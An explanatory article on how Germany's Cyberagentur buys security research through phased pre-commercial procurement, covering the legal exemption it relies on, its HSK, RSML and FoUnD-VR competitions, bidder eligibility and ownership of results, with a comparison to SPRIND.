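# How Germany's Cyberagentur commissions research: competitions, phased procurement and intellectual property

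## What is the Cyberagentur, and why does it buy research instead of giving grants?

The Agentur für Innovation in der Cybersicherheit GmbH (Agency for Innovation in Cybersecurity), or Cyberagentur, is a German state company that pays universities, research institutes and firms for early-stage security research. The federal government founded it in 2020 and is its sole owner, and the defence and interior ministries are jointly in charge of it. It is based in Halle, in eastern Germany. The Cyberagentur's 2022 press release *30 Millionen für Forschung zum Schutz kritischer Systeme* describes its mandate as running highly innovative projects that carry a high risk of missing their goal but could be very disruptive if they succeed. The research is meant to eventually benefit "security users", meaning the armed forces, police, intelligence services and similar authorities.

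The agency is small. According to SIGNAL Media's *German Cyber Innovation Agency Tackles Bureaucracy With Tech Challenges* (2026), it has 119 employees and 109 million euros for research programmes in 2026. The news service Science|Business reported the same 109 million as the agency's entire budget, its largest so far, so it is unclear whether the figure includes salaries and offices. Projects are normally at technology readiness levels 1 to 4, on a scale from 1 (a basic principle has been observed) to 9 (a system has been proven in use). Since 2026 the agency may commission projects up to level 6. Its calls range from quantum computers to audio forensics, and several concern AI, including one on robust machine learning and one on forensic methods for auditing AI systems.

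### Grants and research contracts

Public funders mostly support research through grants, but the Cyberagentur mostly orders it through research contracts, which work differently from the first step.

The Cyberagentur writes research questions and then looks for teams to answer them, whereas a grant applicant usually proposes its own project and the funder judges whether it deserves support. "We have already identified the most pressing research questions for you," the agency tells applicants on its page of calls. A project has to address a need. "We do not finance research because it's excellent," Christian Hummert, the agency's managing and scientific director, told Science|Business.

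A grant often covers only part of the costs, especially for companies, which must cover the rest themselves, whereas a research contract has a price like any other service contract. The agency also rules out double payment, so a team cannot charge it for work that another public source already funds.

A grant recipient promises to spend the money on the agreed project and account for it, while a contractor promises to provide something in return for payment. EU procurement law depends on this difference. Recital 4 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014), the main directive on public procurement, limits the procurement rules to the acquisition of works, supplies or services for consideration, so they do not cover other ways of paying out public money. A German reform that the Bundestag passed in April 2026 adds a sharper test. cosinex's *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Vergabe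 öffentlicher Aufträge* (2026), a side-by-side comparison of the old and new statute, gives the new wording. A contract is for consideration only if each side binds itself to perform in return for the other's performance, and if either side could enforce the other's performance in court. An order for a tested laboratory prototype would meet this test, but an award that lets a university abandon its project and return the unspent money probably would not.

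Grant recipients normally own what they discover, but a customer who buys research can negotiate over ownership. The Cyberagentur does this and keeps part of the ownership, which lets it veto use of the results abroad.

Grant recipients whose experiments fail have usually done nothing wrong, as long as they spent the money as intended. The Cyberagentur also tells applicants that projects may fail and that it accepts the risk, so a disappointing result is not in itself a breach of contract. But the agency monitors progress closely and, according to Hummert, cuts projects that fall short.

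Buying research has fairly clear advantages for an agency that wants something its security users can work with in ten to fifteen years. The agency can set the problem, drop weak teams and keep some control over the results. But it also becomes a public buyer, and ordinary procurement law suits research badly. A buyer must describe what it wants as clearly and exhaustively as possible, so that offers are comparable. The statute lets the buyer describe a task to solve instead of a finished specification, but offers are still hard to compare when nobody knows which approach will work.

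### Pre-commercial procurement

The Cyberagentur's answer is pre-commercial procurement (PCP), in which a public body buys research and development from several competing suppliers before any product exists. The definition comes from the European Commission's *Pre-commercial Procurement* (2007), a policy communication of 14 December 2007. It has these elements:

- The buyer orders research and development services only. These can run from exploring solutions through prototypes to a small first test series, but they exclude production in quantity and routine adaptation of existing products.
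- Several suppliers work on the same problem in phases. The buyer evaluates them after each phase and keeps the best, a step known as down-selection.
- Buyer and suppliers share the risks and benefits. The buyer does not reserve the results exclusively for itself.
- Any later purchase of the finished product in commercial quantities is a separate procurement, under the ordinary rules. A supplier that developed a working test series has no guarantee of winning it.

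The third element affects the price. The Commission contrasts PCP with "exclusive development", in which the buyer takes all the rights and the supplier cannot resell its work. Suppliers charge more for that. If a supplier keeps rights with a market value, it should compensate the buyer, for example through a lower price. Suppose exclusive development costs one million euros per team, and the rights each team could keep, less the risks it takes on, are worth 200,000. Shared development then costs 800,000 euros per team, so a buyer with four million euros can pay for five teams instead of four. The Commission argues that shared rights make it cheaper to run competitors side by side, and that having competitors reduces the danger of depending on one supplier.

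The Commission made an exception for defence and security, where it accepted that exclusive development can be justified because results may have to stay secret. The Cyberagentur works in that field but has still chosen PCP, with partial ownership as a compromise. Its 2026 call on disinformation in virtual reality ends with one supplier, although the Commission advises keeping at least two until the last phase.

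Pre-commercial procurement (PCP) dates from 2007, not 2017 as Science|Business says in its profile of Hummert. The Commission also counts from 2007 in its *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act*, which accompanied a legislative proposal of September 2026. The Commission created no new legal power in 2007. It drew attention to an "existing but underutilised opportunity" in the directives of the time, partly because, by its count, the United States spent twenty times as much as Europe on buying research and development. The proposed regulation for the next Horizon Europe research programme, in the text on EU Monitor, would put the 2007 elements into a one-sentence legal definition. The Cyberagentur first used PCP in June 2022, for a 30-million-euro competition on protecting critical systems.

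### The research exemption

PCP is possible because much of research procurement lies outside procurement law. Article 14 of the European Union's directive gets there in a roundabout way. It brings contracts for research and development services under the directive only if they fall within certain classification codes and meet two conditions:

(a) the benefits go exclusively to the contracting authority, for use in the conduct of its own affairs, and

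(b) the authority pays for the service in full.

Both must hold. If either fails, the directive does not apply.

Germany's version is section 116(1) no. 2 of its competition act, the GWB. *Vergabe von öffentlichen Aufträgen und Konzessionen* (2026), the federal online edition from Gesetze im Internet, states the rule in reverse, exempting research and development services unless they fall within the same codes and meet both conditions. Where the directive refers to benefits, the German text requires that the results become exclusively the buyer's property. The April 2026 reform did not change this section.

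Suppose the agency orders a one-million-euro study on detecting tampered training data. If the agency pays the full amount and takes every right in the results for its own use, both conditions hold and procurement law applies. If it pays the full amount but the team keeps a patent and may sell the method to banks, condition (a) fails and the contract is exempt. If the agency takes every right but the team pays 300,000 euros of the cost, condition (b) fails and the contract is also exempt.

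The Cyberagentur's practice looks most like the second variant. Its partial ownership therefore serves a legal purpose as well as a protective one, because an agency that took full ownership and paid the full cost would lose the exemption.

Hummert told Science|Business that Germany's military procurement office at first called the agency's approach illegal but now asks for training sessions. The article gives only his account, without the office's reasons or reply. The wording of section 116 favors the agency's position, at least where its contracts actually leave contractors a share of the benefits or the costs. Labeling a contract "PCP" would not exempt it if the agency kept all the benefits and paid all the costs.

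### What still binds the agency, and what bidders lose

Under the exemption, none of Part 4 of the GWB applies, including the statutory principles of competition, transparency and equal treatment in section 97. The agency still cannot give contracts to whomever it likes, because the equality guarantee in Germany's constitution binds public bodies even when they buy. The European Commission also makes openness, fairness and non-discrimination part of PCP.

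State aid law reinforces those demands. If a public buyer pays more than the market price for research, the European Commission will normally treat the arrangement as state aid, which the member state must notify to the Commission for assessment. An open competition among several teams is the obvious way to show that the buyer paid the market price.

Budget law sets a further limit, since the money is federal. In the call notice for the Cyberagentur's *[FoUnD-VR] Research Platform for Investigating Disinformation in Virtual Reality* (2026), the agency reserves the right to cancel the procedure if the funds do not arrive. Bidders would then bear their own costs unless a contract provides otherwise. Although the procedure falls outside procurement law, the agency bases the right to cancel on an analogy with the federal procurement regulation and takes its grounds for excluding applicants from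 the GWB.

Bidders lose access to special review procedures when Part 4 does not apply. Under ordinary procurement law, a rejected bidder can take its case to a procurement chamber, a specialised review body, and then to a higher regional court. An application to the chamber can halt the award while the case is pending. Before signing, the buyer must tell the losing bidders who won and why their own offers failed, and a contract signed in breach of that duty can be void. These rules are all in Part 4, as is section 97(6), which gives firms the right to insist that the buyer follow the procedure. Outside Part 4, a rejected team can complain to the agency or sue in the ordinary civil courts, but a lawsuit does not automatically stop the award, and the team has to argue from general principles. Suing is unlikely to be worth the expense for a university group with a modest stake in one phase.

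### Two notices from spring 2026

The exemption prescribes no procedure, so the Cyberagentur takes its models from section 119 of the GWB. In an innovation partnership, a buyer negotiates in several phases over something not yet on the market and then purchases the result. A competitive dialogue is for buyers who know their need but not the best way to meet it. Applicants first prove their suitability in a call for participation, and the buyer then discusses every aspect of the contract with the firms it has selected. Neither model fits PCP exactly. The innovation partnership includes the purchase that PCP keeps separate, which is presumably why the agency describes its procedure only as "based on" one.

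The Cyberagentur used the innovation partnership for the virtual-reality call, published on 30 April 2026 with an estimated value of about 6.6 million euros. In the call, it invokes section 116(1) no. 2, describes the EU-wide publication as voluntary, and enters "none" for review deadlines because procurement law does not apply.

Five days later, the Cyberagentur published *Software Security Score (3S)* (2026), a notice for a method of rating how secure software is. This is also a PCP with the same classification code, but it uses the competitive dialogue procedure, and the notice does not mention section 116. It refers bidders seeking a review to section 160(3) no. 4 of the GWB, which sets a deadline of 15 calendar days from the buyer's refusal to remedy a complaint.

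The two entries are hard to reconcile. Section 160 belongs to Part 4 and governs applications to a procurement chamber. If the research exemption covers the software call, the deadline does not apply. If it does not cover the call, bidders are entitled to go to a chamber, yet the Cyberagentur lists itself as the review body, as it also does in the virtual-reality notice. The choice of a competitive dialogue does not show whether the exemption applies, because that depends on who benefits and who pays. The conflict may come from standard text left in the form. A notice cannot create a remedy that the statute withholds, but a cautious bidder would still meet the 15-day deadline.

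Common EU rules may eventually remove some of this uncertainty. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a European Innovation Act, which ERA Portal Austria (2026) reports includes a common procedure for buying research and development. A parallel proposal would replace the 2014 procurement directives with a single regulation. *From three Directives to one Regulation*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, says that regulation leaves research services, including PCP, to the Innovation Act. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to both proposals. Even if they do, the Commission says defence buyers would not have to follow the new research rules for military or sensitive security procurement. The Cyberagentur gives "defence" as its activity in both notices, so it could probably continue much of its work as before, though a general security score for software might be harder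 to classify as defence.

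## How does a competition run, from the call to the last team?

The Cyberagentur runs its competitions in much the same way whichever procurement model it borrows from. Teams apply with a proposal or a short outline, the agency pays the best of them to write a detailed concept, and a shrinking number of teams then do the research. The 2026 call on disinformation in virtual reality, FoUnD-VR, is a compact example.

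### From the partnering event to the research contract

Before publishing a call, the agency often holds a partnering event where universities and companies can meet and form consortia. It held one before its October 2026 call, worth about 6.5 million euros, on operating systems controlled by AI. Philippe Krajsic, the research officer quoted by the Cyberagentur (2026), hoped that the event had produced strong consortia. Two weeks later, a call on insider threats also followed a partnering event, according to idw's *Ne-Trust* (2026). The events probably also work as an informal market consultation, since the agency can see who is interested before the call goes out.

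The agency then publishes a notice across the EU. Applicants had about eight weeks to respond in the FoUnD-VR competition. They have six weeks in the competition on AI operating systems and twelve in the one on insider threats.

In the FoUnD-VR call for participation, the Cyberagentur asks for an application form and a project outline on a set template, in German or English. Applicants use the form to prove their suitability by showing that they can afford to finish the research, for example with turnover from similar work, equity or private funding, and that they have the staff for it, with CVs, publications and references. The agency sets no minimum turnover and looks at the evidence as a whole, which should help start-ups. The contract documents are still drafts when teams apply, and the agency may revise them before sending them to the applicants it selects.

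The field then narrows as follows:

1. **Detailed concepts:** at most six teams work out their outlines in full.
2. **Research phase, part 1:** at most two contractors identify methods of deception in virtual reality and study them empirically.
3. **Research phase, part 2:** one contractor develops and tests protection against those methods.

The agency estimates a duration of 36 months and a value of 6,590,189 euros before VAT. The value includes the detailed concepts, so the agency evidently plans to pay for them. Each step depends on the federal budget providing the money.

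The notice does not split the total between the phases, so this rough guess assumes that each concept earns 100,000 euros, as in an earlier competition, and that the rest is divided into three equal shares, one for each of the two contractors in part 1 and one for the contractor in part 2. Each share would be about 2 million euros. The winner would receive about 4.1 million euros, or 62 percent of the total, and the runner-up about 2.1 million. The other four teams would receive 100,000 euros each.

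### HSK: from nineteen proposals to two projects

The agency's first pre-commercial procurement was HSK, the 30-million-euro competition on existential risks from cyberspace. The agency sought research on preventing, detecting, responding to and attributing attacks on public authorities and critical infrastructure. The Cyberagentur's tender page, *Existential risks from the cyber and information space*, classifies HSK as an open procedure, in which anyone can submit a full proposal without first passing a separate suitability round.

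According to the Cyberagentur (2022), 80 people attended an online event in June 2022, and applicants asked more than 100 questions before the deadline on 23 August. The agency received 19 proposals, most of them from consortia or from a leader with several subcontractors. The proposals involved 42 companies, 32 universities and research institutes, and one public authority. Ten of the participants came from abroad, including from France, Estonia and Israel.

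The agency filled all six planned places. Its law firm, FPS (2022), confirmed the six contracts in December 2022. Each team received 100,000 euros to develop its concept, according to the Universität Hamburg's *2,5 Millionen Euro* (2023), and in July 2023 three of the six moved on to research. The university's project, SOVEREIGN, received about 2.5 million euros for this phase.

The three teams presented their work at a symposium on 20 August 2024, and the jury kept two, ATTRIBUT and SOVEREIGN. MANTRA, led by the company Asvin, did not advance. The Cyberagentur gives each remaining team up to 10 million euros for the next phase, the longest in the competition. ATTRIBUT, at the University of Magdeburg, works on detecting malicious code that attackers send through hidden channels. SOVEREIGN is building a largely automated defence platform for critical infrastructure.

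The table shows the teams' odds and the funding. The total for the first research phase assumes that each of the three teams received as much as SOVEREIGN did.

| Stage | Teams | Survived the previous cut | Payment per team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals, 2022 | 19 | – | none | – |
| Detailed concepts, 2022–23 | 6 | 32% | €100,000 | €0.6 million |
| First research phase, 2023–24 | 3 | 50% | about €2.5 million | about €7.5 million |
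| Long research phase, from 2024 | 2 | 67% | up to €10 million | up to €20 million |

An applicant's chance of reaching the long research phase was therefore 2 in 19, or about 11 percent. The odds improved for the remaining teams with every cut, and most of the eliminated applicants received no money from the agency.

The long phase takes up to two thirds of the 30 million euro budget. Including their earlier payments, the two finalists, ATTRIBUT and SOVEREIGN, receive up to 25.2 million, or 84 percent of the budget. The four teams that won a contract and later dropped out received a total of about 2.9 million, nearly all of it for MANTRA. The remaining 1.9 million does not appear in these figures. It may cover a later phase, or the other two teams may have cost more than SOVEREIGN in 2023–24.

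The agency said in August 2022 that HSK had four phases, but a year later the Universität Hamburg said it had five. The agency counts the paid concepts as phase 1 and the research that began in September 2023 as phase 2, so the long phase is phase 3. The two totals agree if the university counted the application round as a phase. In that case one more phase should follow the current one, though it is unclear whether it would involve another elimination. In May 2026 the Cyberagentur's programme page, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (HSK)*, still listed the competition as running, with both ATTRIBUT and SOVEREIGN as contractors.

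The two may no longer really be rivals. When the agency chose them, Gerald Walther, who leads its work on critical infrastructure, said the next phase would focus more on finding synergies between them. That is sensible if their results complement each other, but it weakens the competitive pressure that PCP is supposed to create.

MANTRA kept its fees for the work it had done before it was dropped. Walther said that Asvin and its subcontractors could use the results to compete for future research contracts, possibly with the agency again, and that the agency was considering some of the topics MANTRA had raised. How freely a dropped team can use its results depends on the contract's ownership terms, which the next section covers. Teams that fail at the application stage are worse off because they have paid for their own proposals.

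### Robust and Secure Machine Learning: three teams, then the same three

The second competition, Robust and Secure Machine Learning (RSML), started in spring 2023 and concerns protecting AI systems from manipulation, such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to mislead a model. It aims to prove that a system stays within defined limits even under attack, and to find out where such proof is impossible. The Cyberagentur's tender page, *Robust and Secure Machine Learning (RSML)* (2024), describes a negotiated procedure after a call for participation, with results between basic research and a laboratory prototype.

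At the launch, the Cyberagentur (2023) announced five phases over five years. It planned to evaluate the results after each phase and gradually reduce the field until one team remained. It now counts six phases:

| Phase | Dates | Teams | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | from April 2023 | 11 | short concepts |
| 2 | from November 2023, for six months | 5 | detailed concepts |
| 3 | December 2024 to November 2025 | 3 | securing the data that AI systems learn from |
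| 4 | from January 2026 | 3 | securing the training process |
| 5 | after phase 4 | up to 3 | further research |
| 6 | planned for around the end of 2027 | 1 | tests in a realistic environment |

The Cyberagentur's *Focus* (2023) describes the first cut, which selected five teams from eleven short concepts (45 percent). The second cut kept three of the five (60 percent). A six-month concept phase that began in November 2023 would have ended around May 2024, but research did not start until December. The teams apparently waited about half a year for evaluation and contracts, which is a long time for a university group to keep staff available.

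When phase 3 began, the Cyberagentur put the budget for phases 2 to 5 at 25 million euros. In its announcement of phase 4, it described the same 25 million as the funding for the whole programme. If the earlier statement is more exact, phase 6 will need additional money.

In phase 3, all three teams worked on data in different ways. One developed a modular toolkit with new metrics for building reliable systems. Another used AI agents that take turns attacking and defending a system to find its weaknesses. The third built a framework for verifying machine learning applications, with a central operations centre as its interface. All three passed the evaluation and went on to phase 4.

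The agency had planned to narrow the field step by step, but it cut nobody. The Cyberagentur's *AI training under fire*, which announced phase 4, calls the evaluation successful but gives no scores or ranking. It says another evaluation at the end of phase 4 will narrow the field further "if necessary". The agency therefore seems to be holding teams to a minimum standard that all of them can meet, rather than ranking them against each other.

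Working that way makes sense here because the three approaches are hard to compare. A toolkit, a pair of agents and a verification framework have different uses. The subject also changes with each phase, and a team that is average at securing data may be the best at securing training. Cutting teams after phase 3 would have meant judging them on data alone, although the agency intends to award phase 6 for the most innovative research across phases 3 to 5, together with the best proposal for the final phase.

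A less flattering explanation is that juries find it hard to drop a team that has done decent work. The published information does not show which explanation is right, but this one would become more plausible if a third team survived phase 4 as well. If phase 4 lasts a year, as phase 3 did, the decision on which teams continue is due around the turn of the year.

Keeping the third team leaves less money for the other two. If the five detailed concepts cost 100,000 euros each and the rest of the 25 million is spread evenly over phases 3 to 5, each phase has about 8.2 million euros. Three teams would get 2.7 million each, while two would get 4.1 million each, so each of the two strongest teams would get about 1.4 million euros less per phase if the third stays.

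### Who decides, and on what grounds?

Each competition's jury combined the agency's own researchers with two outside members from security authorities. In HSK the outside members were Harald Niggemann of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's civilian cybersecurity authority, and Christoph Kühn, a lieutenant colonel at the armed forces' cyber security centre. In RSML one came from the BSI and the other from a centre that plans the armed forces' digital capabilities.

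The two HSK jurors described their work in the Cyberagentur's *Competition promotes innovative research approaches*, an interview given after about a year on the jury. Kühn had applied when the agency was looking for jurors in July 2022, and by the interview had spent more than 20 working days on the role. Kühn read many of the documents outside working hours because, as a department head in an operational unit, Kühn could not set aside whole days for reading. Niggemann drew on experience but stayed willing to question established solutions if a new idea was well-founded and plausible.

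The advantage of such a jury is that people who may one day use the results help choose the research. Kühn noted that the agency had no permanent staff with extensive military experience at the time, so an outside juror added a view it lacked. But neither jury includes an academic from outside the agency. The agency also writes the research questions, pays the teams and supervises their work, so two outsiders with demanding day jobs are the main check on its judgement.

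The criteria are only partly public. For RSML, the agency says it selects solutions in stages, using criteria in the tender documents. The FoUnD-VR notice lists the suitability criteria in detail but has no award criteria or weights for judging a concept, and refers applicants to a separate document on the procedure. The agency's later explanations are broad. Walther said that ATTRIBUT and SOVEREIGN had convinced the HSK jury with their scientific ambition and their potential usefulness to security authorities. The RSML jury looked for potentially groundbreaking approaches. Criteria like these leave a lot of room for judgement. This is hard to avoid in early research, but it also makes it hard for a losing team to show that the jury was wrong.

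The agency also seems to check progress between the formal evaluations. The *Jahresforschungsbericht 2025* (2025), its annual research report, says that the Cyberagentur, unlike ordinary research funders, steers projects strategically and accompanies them from start to finish. This fits Hummert's remark that the agency cuts projects that fall short.

### Cutting early or cutting late

Every cut saves money for the remaining teams, but an early cut is based on little evidence. The HSK jury rejected 13 of 19 teams based on written proposals. It rejected three more after seeing concepts that had cost 100,000 euros each, and only MANTRA was rejected after doing substantial research. If one of the 13 had the best idea but described it badly, the agency will probably never find out.

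Waiting longer would have been costly, though. Had the agency taken all six teams into the first research phase at 2.5 million euros each, that phase would have cost 15 million, half the budget. ATTRIBUT and SOVEREIGN could then have received at most about 7.2 million each for the long phase instead of 10 million. Keeping three teams instead of two cost only about 2.5 million euros, or 8 percent of the budget, which looks reasonable for giving the jury roughly a year of actual research to compare.

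At the other extreme, the agency can choose one team from the start. In its programme on brain-computer interfaces, it negotiated with applicants and then gave a single start-up, Zander Labs, a budget of 30 million euros. Funding one team avoids duplicated work, but the agency has no second team to turn to if the approach fails.

The value of a second team depends on how likely both teams are to fail together. Suppose each team receives 10 million euros and has a 20 percent chance of producing something useful, independently of the other. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. Giving all 20 million to one team is better only if the extra money raises that team's chance above 36 percent. That seems unlikely in early research, where the main obstacle is often not knowing which approach will work.

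The argument for several teams is weaker if they all face the same obstacle. The Cyberagentur admits on its programme page, *Robust and Secure Machine Learning for Security and Defense-Relevant Systems (RSML)*, that it is uncertain whether the programme's goals can be reached at all. If nobody can prove that a neural network is safe under attack, all three teams will fail, at three times the cost of one. The three RSML approaches are at least quite different, which lowers the risk that a single wrong assumption makes them all fail.

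FoUnD-VR cuts teams earlier than either of the older competitions, going from six to two before any research has started, where HSK and RSML each kept three. The agency may have had little choice, because splitting the budget of 6.6 million euros with a third contractor would have left each team with a rather small project. The last cut, to one team after part 1, is more questionable. Part 1 is about finding ways to deceive people in virtual reality, and part 2 is about protecting them. A team that is very good at the first may be mediocre at the second, and by then the agency will have no other contractor to compare it with. Asking both teams for a small prototype of a protective measure during part 1 would give the jury better evidence at fairly low cost.

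## Who may bid, and who owns the results?

The Cyberagentur accepts teams from well beyond Germany but limits where they may work. In the FoUnD-VR call, it requires contractors and subcontractors to do all of the research in the EU, Switzerland, a NATO member state or a NATO partner country, "in particular" South Korea, Japan, Australia or New Zealand. Work anywhere else needs the agency's written consent in advance, so even a German company would need permission to use its own laboratory in India.

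The list of countries has changed slightly. *Audioforensik* (2025), the Cyberagentur's three-million-euro call for ways to work out where a recording was made, does not name Switzerland but includes countries with an EU stabilisation or association agreement. The change probably matters little, because Switzerland is a NATO partner anyway, and so are several countries with such agreements, including Israel and Ukraine.

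The agency also excludes applicants, consortium members and subcontractors whose registered office is in a country on a list that the interior ministry keeps under section 13(1) no. 17 of the Security Clearance Act (SÜG). The ministry uses the list when it vets people for access to secrets. Neither notice names the countries, so applicants have to look them up.

EU sanctions against Russia add a third test. Applicants must declare that the sanctions do not bar them from public contracts. They must also promise that subcontractors, suppliers or supporting companies that fall under the sanctions will not account for more than 10 percent of the contract value.

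The sanctions also cover companies that are more than half Russian-owned, whereas the interior ministry's list applies only to where a company has its registered office. A German subsidiary of a Russian company would therefore fail, but one whose parent is from another listed country would formally pass both tests.

### What applicants have to prove

Each member of a consortium must show that it has the money and scientific staff for the research, and that no ground for exclusion applies to it. These grounds include insolvency, fines of more than 2,500 euros for breaches of labour law in the past two years, and serious failures in an earlier public contract that led to termination or damages. A jury's decision to drop a team from an earlier competition should not count as such a failure, because losing a comparison is not a breach of contract.

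Subcontractors must prove their capacity only where the applicant relies on it. In the FoUnD-VR call, a company that lends an applicant its financial strength must accept joint liability for the contract to that extent. A company that lends its references or qualifications must confirm that it will do the relevant work itself.

A university can easily cover the scientific part with publications and CVs. Complying with the ban on double payment takes more care, because the university has to separate its researchers' tasks and hours for the agency from those that a public grant already covers.

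A start-up has little turnover to show, but it can offer equity or private funding as evidence instead, join a consortium, or rely on the finances of a partner willing to share the liability. The agency marks both calls as particularly suitable for start-ups. Large firms can meet the financial test easily, but they have more suppliers to check against the sanctions and more foreign sites where they are not allowed to do the work.

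The 19 HSK bids suggest that the rules do not favour one type of applicant. Companies made up 56 percent of the participants and research institutions 43 percent, and each bid had about four participants on average. The figures do not show who led the bids, which matters because the leader usually carries most of the liability.

In a later programme, the Cyberagentur (2025) awarded five contracts, worth about 42 million euros over four years, for research on IT systems whose security can be proved mathematically. Two research institutes and three companies hold the contracts, including the start-up Kry10 from New Zealand and QBayLogic from the Netherlands. Six universities take part, all as subcontractors. Subcontracting probably appeals to universities because they can contribute expertise without answering to the agency for the whole project.

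### Civil clauses

Many German universities have a "civil clause", a commitment not to do military research. Whether this rules out work for the Cyberagentur depends on the clause and the project. The audio forensics call is about finding kidnapped or missing people, which a university could defend as civilian. It would be much harder to defend InSuReCS, a radio programme that the Cyberagentur (2026) put out to tender in August. It aims to make military units harder to locate by their radio signals. But even in the audio forensics notice, the agency gives its field of activity as "defence", which may be enough for a strict ethics committee to object.

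Hummert told Science|Business that most academics refused the agency's money four years earlier, but that the same people now ask to do military research. The Cyberagentur also says in its annual accounts and management report, *Jahresabschluss & Lagebericht 2024* (2025), that reservations about research with both civilian and military uses have declined. Both statements come from the agency, and neither includes figures. Because changed attitudes do not repeal a clause, a researcher who wants to bid may still need the university's approval.

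### Who owns an invention by default?

Paying for research does not make the customer the owner of the results. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) explains the rules in *Rechte des geistigen Eigentums bei staatlicher, staatlich beauftragter oder geförderter Forschung* (2022). The right to a patent belongs to the inventor, whoever funded the research. An employee who makes an invention at work must report it to the employer, which acquires all the economic rights unless it releases the invention within four months. If the employer acquires the rights, the employee can claim reasonable compensation.

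University staff get better terms. If the university exploits their invention, they receive 30 percent of the gross income, according to IHK Niederbayern, a Bavarian chamber of commerce. They can also invoke academic freedom to keep an invention to themselves, and then they do not have to report it.

If the Cyberagentur wants to own a result, it needs a contract with the inventor's employer. The contract can transfer future inventions in advance if it identifies them clearly enough, and the agency then owns each invention as soon as it exists. A university must first make sure that it will get the rights from its own researchers. Under the federal economics ministry's model contracts for commissioned research, when the customer is to own the results, researchers who could invoke academic freedom must accept the contract's duties in writing before they join the project.

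The ministry's model also sets a separate price for each right that the university transfers. This helps the inventors, because a single lump sum for the research and the rights would leave it unclear what their 30 percent applies to.

### What the Cyberagentur wants to own

The agency's statements about ownership do not quite match. *Fragen zu IP-relevanten Themen*, a Cyberagentur questionnaire for InSuReCS, states that the agency is expected to secure 100 percent of the new intellectual property unless economic or legal reasons, justified in advance, prevent this. But Hummert mentioned to Science|Business only partial ownership with a veto on use abroad, and stricter control over the results if a team comes from outside Europe.

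Both can be true if full ownership is the starting point and partial ownership is the usual exception. The questionnaire suggests this, since the agency asks how a full transfer would affect the price and whether companies want particular licence models. The agency might take less than full ownership if a full transfer would be too expensive or could risk losing the research exemption.

The Cyberagentur seems unhappy with the rule. In its accounts for 2024, it lists the "rigid" requirements on intellectual property and liability as a business risk. It began revising the underlying documents with its owner, the federal government, in 2022 and had not finished when it published the accounts in August 2025. The questionnaire suggests that full ownership was still the official aim in 2026.

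Neither the FoUnD-VR notice nor the audio forensics notice contains ownership terms. Bidders should look for them in the draft tender documents, which the agency posts on the federal platform evergabe-online. The drafts can still change, so bidders should check the terms again before making a binding offer.

The agency has published a complete agreement for HAL2027, a prize contest for ideas. Under the Cyberagentur's *Vereinbarung (Dokument 3)* (2026), each of three finalists receives 40,000 euros for a detailed concept, plus a prize of 20,000 to 100,000 euros. In return, the agency and the federal government get exclusive, permanent and worldwide rights to use the concept.

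The finalists also may not publish the idea or pass it on until the agency puts it out to tender or three years have passed, whichever comes first. They may not develop it themselves for three years, even if no patent or copyright could protect it. If a finalist develops it anyway and the result can be protected, the agency may buy the result at the usual industry rate.

These strict terms cover ideas and do not automatically apply to research contracts. But the contest's stated purpose in the agreement is to commission research based on the winning ideas and later use the results exclusively for Germany's security interests. This purpose is closer to the questionnaire than to Hummert's account.

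### Does full ownership fit EU law?

Full ownership fits state aid law better than it fits pre-commercial procurement. As the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain, the European Commission accepts that a buyer using PCP has paid the market price, and therefore given no state aid, in particular when four conditions hold:

1. The selection is open, transparent and non-discriminatory, with criteria fixed in advance.
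2. All interested bidders can see the planned contract terms, including those on intellectual property, before the tender begins.
3. The suppliers get no preferential treatment if a public buyer later orders the finished product in commercial quantities.
4. Either the buyer receives all the intellectual property rights, and anyone may spread the results that no such right protects, or the suppliers keep their rights but give the buyer free and unlimited access and license third parties at market terms.

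The research service quotes the Commission's 2014 framework, which the Commission replaced later in 2022 without changing the basic test.

A full transfer meets the first half of condition 4, but secrecy can prevent it from meeting the second, because nobody can freely share a result that the agency has classified. Partial ownership with a veto also fits the condition poorly, since the supplier keeps some rights but cannot promise licences to third parties if the agency may block a customer in France or Japan. Either arrangement may still be legal, because meeting the four conditions is sufficient but not required. The agency would then have to argue more generally that competition produced a fair price for the rights it received.

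Full ownership is harder to reconcile with pre-commercial procurement (PCP). An agency that takes every right is buying exclusive development instead of sharing the benefits with suppliers, even if it runs the competition in phases. The Commission's exception for defence and security is only a policy and does not bring the contract under the research exemption.

The Cyberagentur could argue that it keeps the exemption even if it owns all the results. The exemption is lost only if the buyer takes the results for use in its own affairs, and the agency mostly commissions research for others, such as the police and the armed forces. A court might accept this argument for the police forces of the German states, which are separate public bodies. The argument is weaker for the federal armed forces, because the federal government owns the agency. Leaving teams a real share of the rights is safer.

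### How SPRIND does it

SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, also uses PCP but asks for much less. SPRIND's *FAQ* (2026), which explains its terms as of April, makes the contrast fairly clear:

| | Cyberagentur | SPRIND |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | agency secures all new rights, with exceptions | team keeps the results |
| Agency's own use | as owner or part-owner | non-exclusive right, on request |
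| Use abroad | agency has a veto | no general veto, but a sale of the results must not conflict with public interests or security |
| Negotiation | agency asks companies about their preferences | same terms for every team |

SPRIND's terms still let it demand ownership of the results, free of charge, if a team does not bring them to market within an agreed period. Teams must also pay for their own patents, and anyone who buys the results must take over the team's obligations to SPRIND.

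SPRIND says it needs its right of use because of EU state aid law. Its terms resemble the second option in condition 4, in which suppliers keep their rights and give the buyer access. The Cyberagentur's claim to full ownership is therefore a choice by the federal government, presumably for security reasons, and not a requirement of PCP or state aid rules. The Cyberagentur wants prototypes for security users, so it has more reason to worry about who else gets them than SPRIND, which mainly wants to create successful companies.

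A free licence would be enough to give those users access, even without ownership. The Cyberagentur's *FAQ* (2024) states that the knowledge gained is made available to the Federal Republic, which such a licence would allow. The agency needs stronger rights only to keep the results from others.

### A start-up that wants to license abroad

A hypothetical start-up in Dresden has developed, under a research contract, a way to detect tampered training data. A Canadian company offers it 400,000 euros for a non-exclusive licence.

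If the Cyberagentur owns all the results, the start-up has no results to license. The Canadian company would have to deal with the agency, and probably also with the start-up if the method relies on software the start-up had before the contract. If the agency owns only part of the results, the start-up can negotiate but needs the agency's consent. Under SPRIND's terms, the start-up could normally sign the deal. German and EU export controls would apply in every case.

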